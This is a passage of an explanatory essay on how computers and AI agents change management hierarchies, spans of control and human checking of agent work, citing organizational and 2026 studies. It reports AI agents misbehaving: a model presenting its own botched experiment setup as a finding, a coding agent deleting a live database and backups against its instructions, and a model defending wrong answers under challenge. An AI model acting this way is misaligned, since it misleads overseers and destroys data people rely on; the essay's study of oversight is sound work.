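Klatzky devised this explanation after the data contradicted the original one, so it warrants some caution. But it passed a further test. If authority comes down one level at a time, automation should affect lower-level decisions only through higher-level ones, and the data showed this pattern.

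J. F. George (1986) found a similar link between computers and delegation in 224 city governments, but thought that lower-level managers had taken authority themselves instead of waiting for their superiors to delegate it. A clerk who supervises an agent can stop payments openly if her director has given her that power, but if she quietly started doing so on her own, she may lose the power the first time a supplier complains.

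### Why the reviewers drew no firm conclusion

Pinsonneault and Kraemer preferred the nine studies because there were more of them, they covered more kinds of organization, and most were more systematic. The reviewers even said that computers probably increased the number of middle managers. But the nine were just as vague as the others about who counted as a middle manager, and most dealt only with systems for day-to-day operations.

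Another weakness of the surveys is that they compared organizations with one another, and a complicated organization may need both more computers and more managers. Klatzky found that the agencies' size and formal personnel rules could not explain the result, but that check covers only one of the surveys.

Counting the studies on each side also ignores the possibility that computers have different effects in different places. Daniel Robey's 1981 study, which the reviewers placed among the seven, suggests that they do. In most of the eight organizations he examined, in five countries, new management systems left the formal structure unchanged and reinforced the existing distribution of authority.

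### A table with four answers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer combined two explanations. One is that computers replace managers whose work is routine and help those whose work requires judgment. The other is that people who control computers use them for their own purposes. Top managers want to save money and have some reason to distrust middle managers, who can withhold information or slant what they pass up. Middle managers want bigger departments because their pay and status depend on department size, and a computer project is a good opportunity to ask for more staff.

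This gives two questions to ask about any organization: who makes the major decisions about computing, and who makes most of the other decisions?

| | Top managers make most other decisions | Middle managers make many other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Top managers control computing** | Large fall in middle managers | Small fall |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small rise | Large rise |

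In the top left cell, middle managers mostly pass on information and apply rules, and their superiors can buy a system that does both. The regional finance manager of the 1950s who summarized unpaid invoices for the director would be easy to cut.

In the top right cell, top managers still want to save money on middle managers but can computerize only part of what middle managers do. The number of middle managers may stay the same while the rest of the organization grows.

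Middle managers in the bottom left cell have routine jobs, but they choose the computers. They will pick systems that create more need for their judgment, such as ones that produce reports only they can explain. Their superiors make most of the important decisions, which limits how far this can go.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer expected the most growth in the bottom right cell. Middle managers there can give their routine work to the computer, keep the interesting decisions and find more of them to make.

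Who controls computing determines the direction of the change, and the other question affects only its size. The reviewers gave control of computing more weight because earlier research had found that it mattered more. This fits well with Blau's manufacturers, where decisions tended to move down to plants that had their own computer and up from plants that relied on one at head office. But plants that already made their own decisions were probably more likely to get their own computer.

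### A gas company and 157 cities

Pinsonneault and Kraemer designed the table to explain the sixteen studies, so it is no surprise that it fits them. They first tested it on new evidence at a natural gas distributor they called Energy Inc., where they interviewed 15 managers and examined documents from 1984 to 1991. Top managers controlled both computing and most other decisions, so the company belonged in the top left cell.

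The number of middle managers fell from 173 in 1988 to 155 in 1991, while total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. The company had deliberately given its department heads more people to manage, along with systems to help them do it. One system let the head of operations see manufacturing data that the appliance section's middle managers used to handle, and two years later the company laid those managers off.

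The test is less conclusive because the company's market changed at almost the same time. Until 1986, Energy Inc. had more than 95 percent of gas sales and distribution in its market. Then deregulation let in competitors, and profits fell until 1990. Most of the systems that helped the company cut managers were already running before 1986, but nobody had used them for that purpose. So the computers did not cause the cuts by themselves, but falling profits might have led the company to cut managers even without them.

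Leavitt and Whisler's simpler theory would also have predicted fewer middle managers at Energy Inc., so the result there cannot show that the table is better. A company where middle managers controlled the computers would have been a more useful test.

In their 1997 follow-up, *Middle Management Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer surveyed 155 city governments. They found that information technology was associated with fewer middle managers where decisions were centralized and more where they were decentralized. They concluded that the effect depended fundamentally on who controlled computing decisions and whose interests the computers served. This is the best evidence for the table, but the cause could partly run the other way, because a city with many powerful middle managers is also more likely to let them choose their own computers.

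Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002), in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, followed two more cities, both in California, from 1985 to 1995. In both, control of computing was centralized under the city manager, so the number of middle managers should have fallen throughout. In the city they called New City, the number rose from 88 to 113 between 1985 and 1990, while revenue grew and the city invested heavily in computers. It fell to 69 by 1995, after revenue dropped sharply. Control of computing did not change, so it cannot explain why the number rose and then fell.

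Computerization may explain how New City made the cuts. A new mapping system scheduled street repairs and sent work orders to three departments, which middle managers had previously coordinated by hand. The city merged the departments and reduced their middle managers from 58 to 31. In the other city, Old City, a senior official said computers had "nothing to do with the city's downsizing". The city had bought hand-held computers for its four water-meter readers and still had four. It also had to hire a network specialist because staff had trouble sharing files. Old City nevertheless cut its middle managers by 24 percent in the same five years. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that computers had made cuts easier in New City but that lack of money had caused the cuts in both cities.

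### Applying the table to AI agents

For AI agents, the first question is who chooses them, sets their permissions and can read their logs. The second is who decides cases that the company's rules do not settle.

If headquarters controls the agents and branch managers only apply its payment rules, the company can run the agents centrally and do without most of those managers. If the managers also settle disputes with suppliers, more of them will stay, but they will oversee agents whose settings they cannot change.

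If the branch managers choose the agents but headquarters makes the other decisions, the managers have an incentive to argue that the agents' work needs careful checking, and to ask for one or two people to do it. If the managers make all of these decisions, the company could end up with twenty different teams of agents and checkers. Two companies using the same software could therefore fit different views, one that supervision moves up and the other that automation creates checking jobs.

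"Control" may also be too broad a word, because it covers both strategic and operating decisions. *Programmable Automation and the Locus of Decision-Making Power*, a study that followed the effects of computer-controlled production over time, separates the two. It found that the new technology flattened the hierarchy but had no effect on strategic decisions. Similarly, a finance director could choose every agent in the company and still let each branch decide which payments to stop.

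The table also has no row for ordinary employees. In 1993 computers were expensive, and a decision made lower down usually needed a manager's approval. Now "anyone can spin up an AI agent", according to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes computer security, calls adoption "widespread and decentralized", with agents in IT, security, engineering and customer-facing departments. In another of the group's surveys (2026), 82 percent of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. If a clerk sets up an agent to chase late invoices and tells nobody, the clerk is its only supervisor.

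AI agent products often give users some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines five commercial agents, most of which let users change or withdraw permissions they had already given. But the products mostly lacked fixed rules that block a forbidden action every time. A user who tells an agent to stay out of the payroll files may have no guarantee that it will.

### Who controls agents inside companies now

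Companies give very different answers about who is in charge. For WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), the Harris Poll surveyed 300 senior American executives in May and June 2026. Asked who was mainly responsible for managing AI risk, 30 percent named the chief information officer, 15 percent named the chief information security officer, and 14 percent said several roles shared it. The rest named other people or teams. Whoever is responsible for AI risk probably has at least some control over the technology, though responsibility and control are not quite the same.

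The answers also differed by rank. Only 4 percent of top executives said responsibility was shared, compared with 20 percent of vice presidents. Top executives were also more likely to be fully confident that they could see which AI tools and agents had access to company data (68 percent, compared with 46 percent of vice presidents). The two groups did not necessarily work for the same companies, but the gap is too large to be chance. Vice presidents are usually closer to the agents, so their answers are probably more accurate. Some companies that seem to belong in the top row of the table may therefore belong in the bottom one.

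Control over agents' permissions is just as divided. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security staff, in which security, development, engineering and IT teams all helped decide what agents could access. When an agent did something it should not have, 28 percent of organizations held security or IT responsible, 25 percent development or engineering, and only 18 percent the business or product owners, while 15 percent were not sure. In an invoice office, the people most likely to know that a payment is wrong work in finance, but judging by these figures, finance would not usually be held responsible for the agent.

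In many of these organizations, what an agent can access depends on the permissions of the person who gives it a task. A finance director's agent can then open more files than a clerk's, even if the software is identical. Technology can therefore reinforce the existing distribution of authority, as it did in most of the organizations Robey studied, even if nobody plans it.

It is harder to find out who reads the logs, and even a director who has every log may be unable to tell whether a clerk or an agent approved a payment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which reports the same survey, 68 percent of organizations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. A likely reason is that 43 percent let agents use shared or generic accounts and 31 percent let them work under an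 employee's identity, according to Help Net Security.

Most of these surveys were funded by companies that sell security or access tools, which benefit if executives think their agents are out of control. The respondents were also mostly executives or technical staff, not the clerks and branch managers who work with agents. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the surveys agree that control is divided and often unclear.

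*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey with the same 82 percent figure and warns that it is rough. The paper proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. This would at least show who was in control. Most companies would need to prepare first, since only 18 percent of those using or piloting agents in WitnessAI's survey had a formal inventory of all their agents with security's approval for each.

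### Whether competition will decide in the end

All of this may matter only for a few years. A company that keeps forty managers to supervise agents when its rival needs ten will have higher costs, and will eventually have to copy the rival or lose customers. On this view, the technology and the market determine the result, and the table describes how office politics delays it.

The case of Energy Inc. supports this view, since its managers did not pursue the savings as long as the company had almost no competition. The flattening that Rajan and Wulf found in large American companies also supports it. The two Californian cities became more alike too, although they had no competitors in the usual sense. In 1985 New City had about 11 middle managers for every 10,000 residents and Old City had about nine. Ten years later both had about six, even though New City had spent far more on computers.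 This is roughly what one would expect if outside pressure mattered more than either the technology or the people who controlled it, though the similarity between two cities could be a coincidence.

Competition has not forced all companies into the same arrangement. Some banks bought the same imaging technology as Cabot and kept their exceptions clerks specialized. The manufacturers Blau studied also had competitors, and whether decisions moved up or down the hierarchy depended on where the computers were. Several arrangements may cost about the same. Competition is also slow to correct poor supervision, because a company that stops checking its agents' payments saves money immediately and may not discover any fraud for years. If its rivals copy it in the meantime, they will all end up with an arrangement that only looks efficient.

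To settle this, researchers would need to follow a large group of competing companies for much longer than five years, which is how long computers could take to affect the number of managers. They would have to record at the start who chose the agents, who set their permissions and who could read their logs. They would then track the number of managers and checkers, the cost of the work and the errors that independent auditors found. They would also have to keep failed companies in the data, because the survivors alone would look more alike than the whole group had been.

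If competition determines who supervises the agents, companies that started with different people in control should become alike, and those that don't change should lose business. The differences should last among equally successful companies if the people in control decide instead. The most convincing evidence would come from a large company that moved control of its agents from branches to headquarters a few regions at a time, in an order unrelated to how well each region was doing. The software and the market would be the same everywhere, so if branch managers started to disappear only after headquarters took control of their region's agents, the agents could not be the whole explanation.

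## How many agents can one person supervise?

A company that supervises its agents with ten managers has an advantage over a rival that uses forty, but only if ten can do the job. That depends on the span of control, the number of agents one supervisor is responsible for. Economists have a simple method for calculating the span for human workers, and it applies fairly well to agents. But it leaves out the time a supervisor spends looking for unreported mistakes, which could easily be most of the work with agents.

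### Dividing a supervisor's day by the questions

The economist Luis Garicano published the best-known model in 2000. It treats a hierarchy as a way of getting problems to people who can solve them. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives a shorter version. Every worker meets problems, some much more common than others. Teaching workers costs money, so the company teaches them to solve the common problems and has them pass the rest up to a manager who can solve all of them. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare the documents and partners deal with the difficult points.

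Suppose a worker can solve a share F of the problems and passes up the rest, 1 − F. Each problem passed up takes h of a manager's time, where one unit of time is how long it takes a worker to get through one problem. Each worker then uses h × (1 − F) of the manager's time, and the number of workers one manager can cover is:

span = 1 / (h × (1 − F))

The number of agents one person can supervise is the time the supervisor has in a day divided by the time each agent's exceptions take. For example, if an invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day and passes three to a supervisor, who spends six minutes on each, it uses 18 minutes of the supervisor's day. A supervisor with 360 minutes available could cover 20 such agents.

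A company can let each manager supervise more workers by teaching the workers to solve more problems themselves, but each new kind of problem is rarer than the last, so each lesson saves less of the manager's time. The company should stop adding lessons when a = h × f × m, where a is the cost of teaching a worker one more kind of problem, f is how often that kind comes up, and m is the cost of a manager's time, including the manager's own training.

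Two predictions follow. If information becomes easier to get, a falls, so workers learn to solve more problems, pass fewer up to managers and need fewer managers. Bloom and colleagues give the example of nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. If communication becomes easier, h falls, and it makes sense to teach workers less and let them ask more. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because they couldn't consult anyone in time, and now they take directions from home.

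Faster communication can raise or lower the number of clerks one supervisor can handle. Suppose a chat tool cuts the time a supervisor spends on each question from six minutes to four. If each clerk then asks five questions a day instead of three, each takes 20 minutes of the supervisor's time instead of 18, and the supervisor can handle 18 clerks instead of 20. If each clerk asks only four, the supervisor can handle about 22.

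### Software in about 1,000 manufacturers

Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up the tasks themselves, and how many people reported directly to the manager. The economists matched the answers to a marketing company's records of each firm's software.

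They treated two kinds of software as sources of information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) puts a company's orders, stocks, deliveries and finances into one system, so a plant manager can look them up. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing does something similar for workers on the factory floor. The communication technology was the intranet, a private network connecting a company's sites.

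Plant managers whose firms had enterprise resource planning (ERP) software scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on autonomy, and those whose firms had an intranet scored about 0.19 lower. A standard deviation measures how much the plants typically differed from one another. Where firms had design and manufacturing software, workers made more of their own decisions and plant managers had more people reporting to them. Where firms had intranets, workers had less autonomy and plant managers had fewer people reporting to them, but those two results could be due to chance.

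The economists calculated the effect of each technology becoming 60 percent more common, roughly the gap between Europe and the United States in computer equipment per hour worked. For ERP, which 34 percent of firms used, that meant a rise of about 20 percentage points and an increase in managers' autonomy of 0.038 standard deviations. They considered this substantial because it matched the effect of a 38 percent rise in the share of employees with degrees. The effect on the span was much smaller. A 60 percent rise in design and manufacturing software went with a span only 0.4 percent wider, or a tenth of a person for a manager with 25 direct reports. This is an average over all firms, most of which would not change their software in this calculation, so the effect could be larger at a plant that installed it.

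Companies that already trusted their plant managers may have been more likely to buy ERP. But a general taste for computers and delegation would not explain why ERP and intranets were associated with opposite results, since firms with ERP were also more likely to have an intranet. Other theories also fit the pattern poorly. If the software had mainly automated workers' tasks, workers should have had fewer decisions to make, and if it had mainly made coordination easier, intranets should have increased managers' autonomy too.

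The economists also estimated ERP's effect using each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, is based. A firm twice as far away was about 24 percent less likely to have ERP, and there is no obvious reason why distance from Walldorf would otherwise affect a plant manager's powers. With this method, they again found that ERP increased autonomy. For SAP's own software, the estimated effect was about nine times the simple estimate, but with a very wide margin of error, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

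These results may help explain why earlier studies of computers and middle managers contradicted each other. Most counted computers or systems without separating information from communication, and a computer provides both. In Bloom and colleagues' data, the number of computers per worker had no clear effect on managers' autonomy.

### Agents in the worker's place

An invoice agent takes the worker's place in Garicano's model, and a better agent solves a larger share of the problems. One instruction can also apply to every agent, so a supervisor can settle a question about a supplier's odd credit notes once instead of twenty times. The number of exceptions should fall as the instructions improve.

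Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended this kind of model to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their version, if AI that can work on its own is fairly basic, it does routine work, and people move towards solving the problems that remain. If it is advanced, people move towards routine work, because the AI is better at the difficult problems. A supervisor who answers twenty agents' questions fits the case where AI is basic, and might not keep that job if it were advanced. AI that works on its own mainly benefits the people who know the most, while AI that can only assist people mainly benefits those who know the least.

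In Garicano's formula, the span grows without limit as F approaches 1, so one person could supervise any number of agents that never ask for help. That is correct if the agents have solved every problem, but an agent may also pass nothing up because it doesn't detect its own mistakes. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because the model assumes that a worker who doesn't know how to solve a problem always passes it up, rather than solving it wrongly and reporting it as done.

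### Adding inspection

In the same invented example, each agent refers three invoices a day to the supervisor and reports the other 97 as finished. The three exceptions take the supervisor 18 minutes. Suppose checking a finished invoice against the order and the delivery note takes two minutes. Checking a tenth of the finished invoices adds 19.4 minutes per agent, which cuts the number of agents one supervisor can cover from 20 to just under ten. Checking all of them adds 194 minutes per agent, which cuts the number to fewer than two.

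Suppose also that 2 percent of the finished work is wrong, and that inspectors find every error in the invoices they look at. This is generous, since attention lapses. For an office with 20 agents, the results are:

| Finished work inspected | Supervisor's minutes per agent per day | Agents per supervisor | Supervisors for 20 agents | Errors per day that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 1 | 39 |
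| A tenth | 37 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 35 |
| All | 212 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 0 |

Inspecting a tenth of the work doubles the number of supervisors and catches only four of the 39 errors. This is a very inefficient way to stop wrong payments, but it tells the company how often its agents are wrong. In a month of 20 working days, the supervisors would inspect about 3,900 invoices and find about 78 errors, enough to show that the true rate is probably between 1.6 and 2.4 percent. A company that inspects nothing can't tell a 2 percent error rate from a 10 percent one until suppliers complain. The sample may also reveal a common cause. If half the errors involve credit notes, one change to the instructions could prevent far more errors than the supervisors found.

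A company could choose what to inspect instead of sampling at random. If the largest tenth of its invoices account for half of the money, inspecting only those would protect half the money for the same effort as checking a random tenth. But the company would learn nothing about the small invoices, where someone who understood the system would have reason to hide fraud.

A supervisor who inspects everything can handle only 1.7 agents, but still gets through about 170 invoices a day, compared with perhaps 100 for a clerk who enters them by hand. The gain is useful, though much smaller than a buyer who had heard "20 agents per person" would expect.

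Inspection also changes which improvements are worth paying for. If the agents stopped referring any invoices to the supervisor, a supervisor who inspected everything could cover 1.8 agents instead of 1.7. Halving the time per inspection to one minute would let the supervisor cover about three. A company that inspects most of its agents' work should therefore care more about how easy the work is to check, for instance whether each payment comes with the matching order and delivery note, than about how rarely the agents ask questions.

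The number of agents is an unreliable measure of a supervisor's workload. A clerk can enter only so many invoices a day, but a company can have one agent handle 2,000 invoices or split them among twenty copies, and the supervisor's work is about the same. Hours of supervision per thousand tasks are harder to manipulate. In the example, a thousand tasks take three hours of supervision with no inspection, about six when a tenth are inspected, and about 35 when all are inspected.

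### Mistakes that look like finished work

Office computers also made errors that nobody flagged, such as when Cabot Bank's software misread amounts. But when they could not process something, they often stopped and left it for a person to handle. An AI agent can usually find some way to complete a task, even one it has misunderstood, and then report success.

Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment testing other models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set the other models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented the failures as a key finding about the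 models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen a clear numerical result. To find the error, they would have had to check how the experiment was set up, which takes longer than reading the conclusion.

The two leading models in that round met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise the same work from an employee, and a person has to find and fix each mistake. Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met it, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that picked its agents by benchmark scores alone could badly misjudge how much checking their work needs.

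These scores measure how much of a research group's checklist a piece of work satisfied, not how often a model makes errors on invoices. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, and most accounts payable work is clearly defined. The 2 percent in the example could be too high or too low.

Omissions are especially hard to inspect for. Surge AI, which sells AI training data, tested agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). One client, Anna, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale was delayed long enough. An inspector who checked every statement in the answer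 would have found no errors. To notice the omission, the inspector would have had to know the rule and consider that the sale might be delayed, which would probably take more than two minutes.

Agents can also act when they should have referred the problem to a supervisor. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, told reporters that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent had been working on a task in a test environment. It used an access token, a kind of digital key, with very broad permissions, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The company later recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted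 our production database”*, which advises some caution about the details because part of the story comes from the chatbot.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and said that it should have asked him first. A model's account of its own behavior, written afterwards to an angry customer, is weak evidence about why it acted. But the deletion is a clear case of an exception that never reached a person. The agent also broke a rule in its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested. So a supervisor who writes one answer into the instructions of twenty agents cannot assume that all twenty will follow it.

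The case also shows that the span of control doesn't matter when the supervisor cannot stop the agent. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, an article for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. He would have done no better watching one agent than twenty, and he would have learned nothing new from inspecting a sample the next morning. A narrower access token, or a block on deletions without approval, could have prevented the damage however many agents he supervised. The same applies to a payment the company cannot recover.

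Such accidents also happen to people who aren't programmers. Tom's Hardware reported that an AI given the clerical task of renumbering pages accidentally deleted a law professor's entire syllabus. The professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

### How far better agents and automatic tests would help

Companies may soon need to inspect less. Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Agents could become similarly reliable at handling invoices.

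If a supervisor's time costs $30 an hour, a two-minute inspection costs $1. When 2 percent of invoices are wrong, inspecting one is worthwhile only if a mistake on it would cost more than $50 on average. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the threshold rises to $500, and an office with mostly small bills could leave nearly all of them uninspected. Even with no inspection, the 20 agents would then let through about four errors a day instead of 39.

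An agent that makes fewer errors per task can still make more errors per day if it also works faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI agents use a computer. The new model scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. If the score is roughly the share of tasks done correctly, the older model would attempt eight tasks in ten hours and fail nearly three, while the newer one would attempt 15 and fail about four. The increase matters for work that grows when agents can do more of it, such as marketing emails, but much less for invoices, where the number of tasks is largely fixed.

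Automatic tests are a stronger argument for wide spans. Suppose software checks all the finished invoices and, like the reviewing model in the earlier example, catches 90 percent of the errors while wrongly holding 2 percent of the correct invoices. In the office with 20 agents, the software would hold about 73 invoices a day. If a supervisor spends six minutes on each, the office needs 2.2 supervisors, almost the same number as for inspecting a tenth of the work by hand, but only about four errors a day would get through instead of 35.

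The company would still have to find out whether the tests catch 90 percent of errors. It could inspect a tenth of the invoices that pass, about 187 a day, which would take roughly one more supervisor. Those inspections would find about two errors a week, or around eight in a month, which is too few to tell a test that catches 95 percent of errors from one that catches 85 percent. The better the tests become, the more finished work people have to inspect to measure what the tests miss. Planting invoices with known errors, much as early computer auditors made up false transactions, would take less work, but it only measures the kinds of error that someone thought of planting.

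To decide whether one person can supervise 20 agents or two, a company needs to know the error rate in work that the agents reported as finished. It should have people check a random sample of that work against independent records. It should also time its inspectors on invoices that include planted errors, because an average of two minutes per inspection is misleading if inspectors miss half the errors. The company should repeat both measurements whenever the supplier changes the model inside the agent.

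The most useful figure would be hours of supervision per thousand invoices, with a fixed limit on the errors that get through. If it fell from year to year, agents and automatic tests would be letting each person supervise more work. The number of agents per supervisor is less useful because it could rise just as fast in an office where people had stopped checking the agents' work.

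## Can people assigned to check an agent's work find its errors?

Checking every invoice helps only if the checker notices the wrong ones. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the best-known argument that automation makes this harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about continuous-process industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator therefore kept the hardest tasks, such as taking over when something unusual went wrong, but lost the everyday practice that had prepared people for them.

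An experienced operator could bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few steps, while a beginner made it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who had only watched for years could lose that skill, and they would have to take over just when something was going wrong. Their knowledge would fade too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

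Watching the machine was also difficult. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people lost attention within about half an hour when they watched a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings did not reliably solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

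Some of this does not apply to an accounts office. Correcting an invoice takes no manual skill, and a doubtful payment can usually wait until tomorrow, while some plant failures leave only seconds to respond. A checker who has to accept or reject each invoice is also more active than an operator watching a dial. But like plant operators, invoice checkers lose knowledge and rarely see errors. Someone who no longer enters invoices gradually forgets which suppliers charge for pallets, and after 49 correct invoices the fiftieth tends to look correct as well. Friedrichsen makes the same case for white-collar work with AI agents in a blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*. He thinks the loss of knowledge is not visible yet because people have only just started using agents and still do much of the work themselves.

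Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with a few studies but does not test it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review from three decades later, found the same problems in three fields that depend heavily on technology, but its case studies were meant to identify where the problems persisted.

### The argument that overseeing weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Bainbridge, arguing in several steps that "oversight degrades the overseer".

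The person who uses an agent usually also oversees it, and so has to judge its actions while trying to finish a job. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick judgments. Automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny) and anchoring (staying close to the first answer one sees) make those judgments worse. Because the agent now does the work, people get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning it. Their skills decline, and newcomers may never acquire them. If developers treat approvals as proof of good work and train on them, agents may become better at producing summaries that are easy to approve.

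The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Some studies found that people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In the interviews with 17 developers, which Passi also worked on, some assumed that an agent had followed its plan. To show a decline in skills, Mitchell and colleagues cite users' own reports, studies of other kinds of automated work, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a model differs from checking the model's work, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to do it. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

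Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize. The second is that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because an agent that improves quickly may also leave fewer errors to catch.

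Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could design software to have people record their own answer before they see the agent's, or to group related changes for review together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and plant known errors to see who is still alert. They could also stop rewarding volume and choose checkers who gain nothing from an approval. Timing people's approvals might reveal fading attention, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance.

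### What people catch and what they miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a task quite close to invoice checking. They showed tables from company reports to 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each table came with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. After three opening tables, each person checked seven more, four of which had a wrong figure. People caught 82 percent of the errors in the digits and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

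Invoices have similar errors. A swapped digit is easy to see when you compare the invoice with the order, but a charge that the contract doesn't allow looks like any other line. If an office's agents made 39 errors a day, half of them figures from the wrong line and half violations of rules, inspectors with these catch rates would miss about 18, even if they looked at every invoice.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers made no real difference, though it was only 75 pence. People rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to type in the right ones. People who liked AI missed more errors than skeptics, so a company that picks its checkers from the most enthusiastic users of agents may be choosing the wrong people. The experiment's main weakness as a guide to office work is that more than half of the figures were wrong. If Bainbridge was right about vigilance, the same people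 would probably do worse if only one figure in fifty were wrong.

People often don't know that they have missed something. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

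A visible failure made the checkers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If alertness fades this quickly, a checker who sees one wrong invoice in fifty will be off guard for most of the day.

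Efforts to help people find an agent's errors by explaining its work better have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In one study, people recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may account for part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

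Questioning the AI model directly may not help either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate answers from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely it defended its answers. A checker who doubts an invoice, for example, would do better to compare it with the delivery note than to question the model.

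Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, people under time pressure did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but their performance fell further when they did. There were few such cases, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

### Evidence in favor of human review

The most encouraging results come from debt cases in Los Angeles, where a creditor can win by default if the debtor does not respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check case files against seven legal requirements. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI model's recommendations with links to the passages it relied on. Students with AI were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster. They sometimes followed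 a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the model's mistakes. On most of the requirements, they were also more accurate than the model alone.

The students had up to ten minutes for each case, while the court's own staff spend about four on average. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Unaided students rejected 73 percent of the files with defects that serious. They also had 80 minutes of training and an explicit checklist, so the extra time explains only part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that an employer who gives people too little time to check work will learn very little about how well they can do it.

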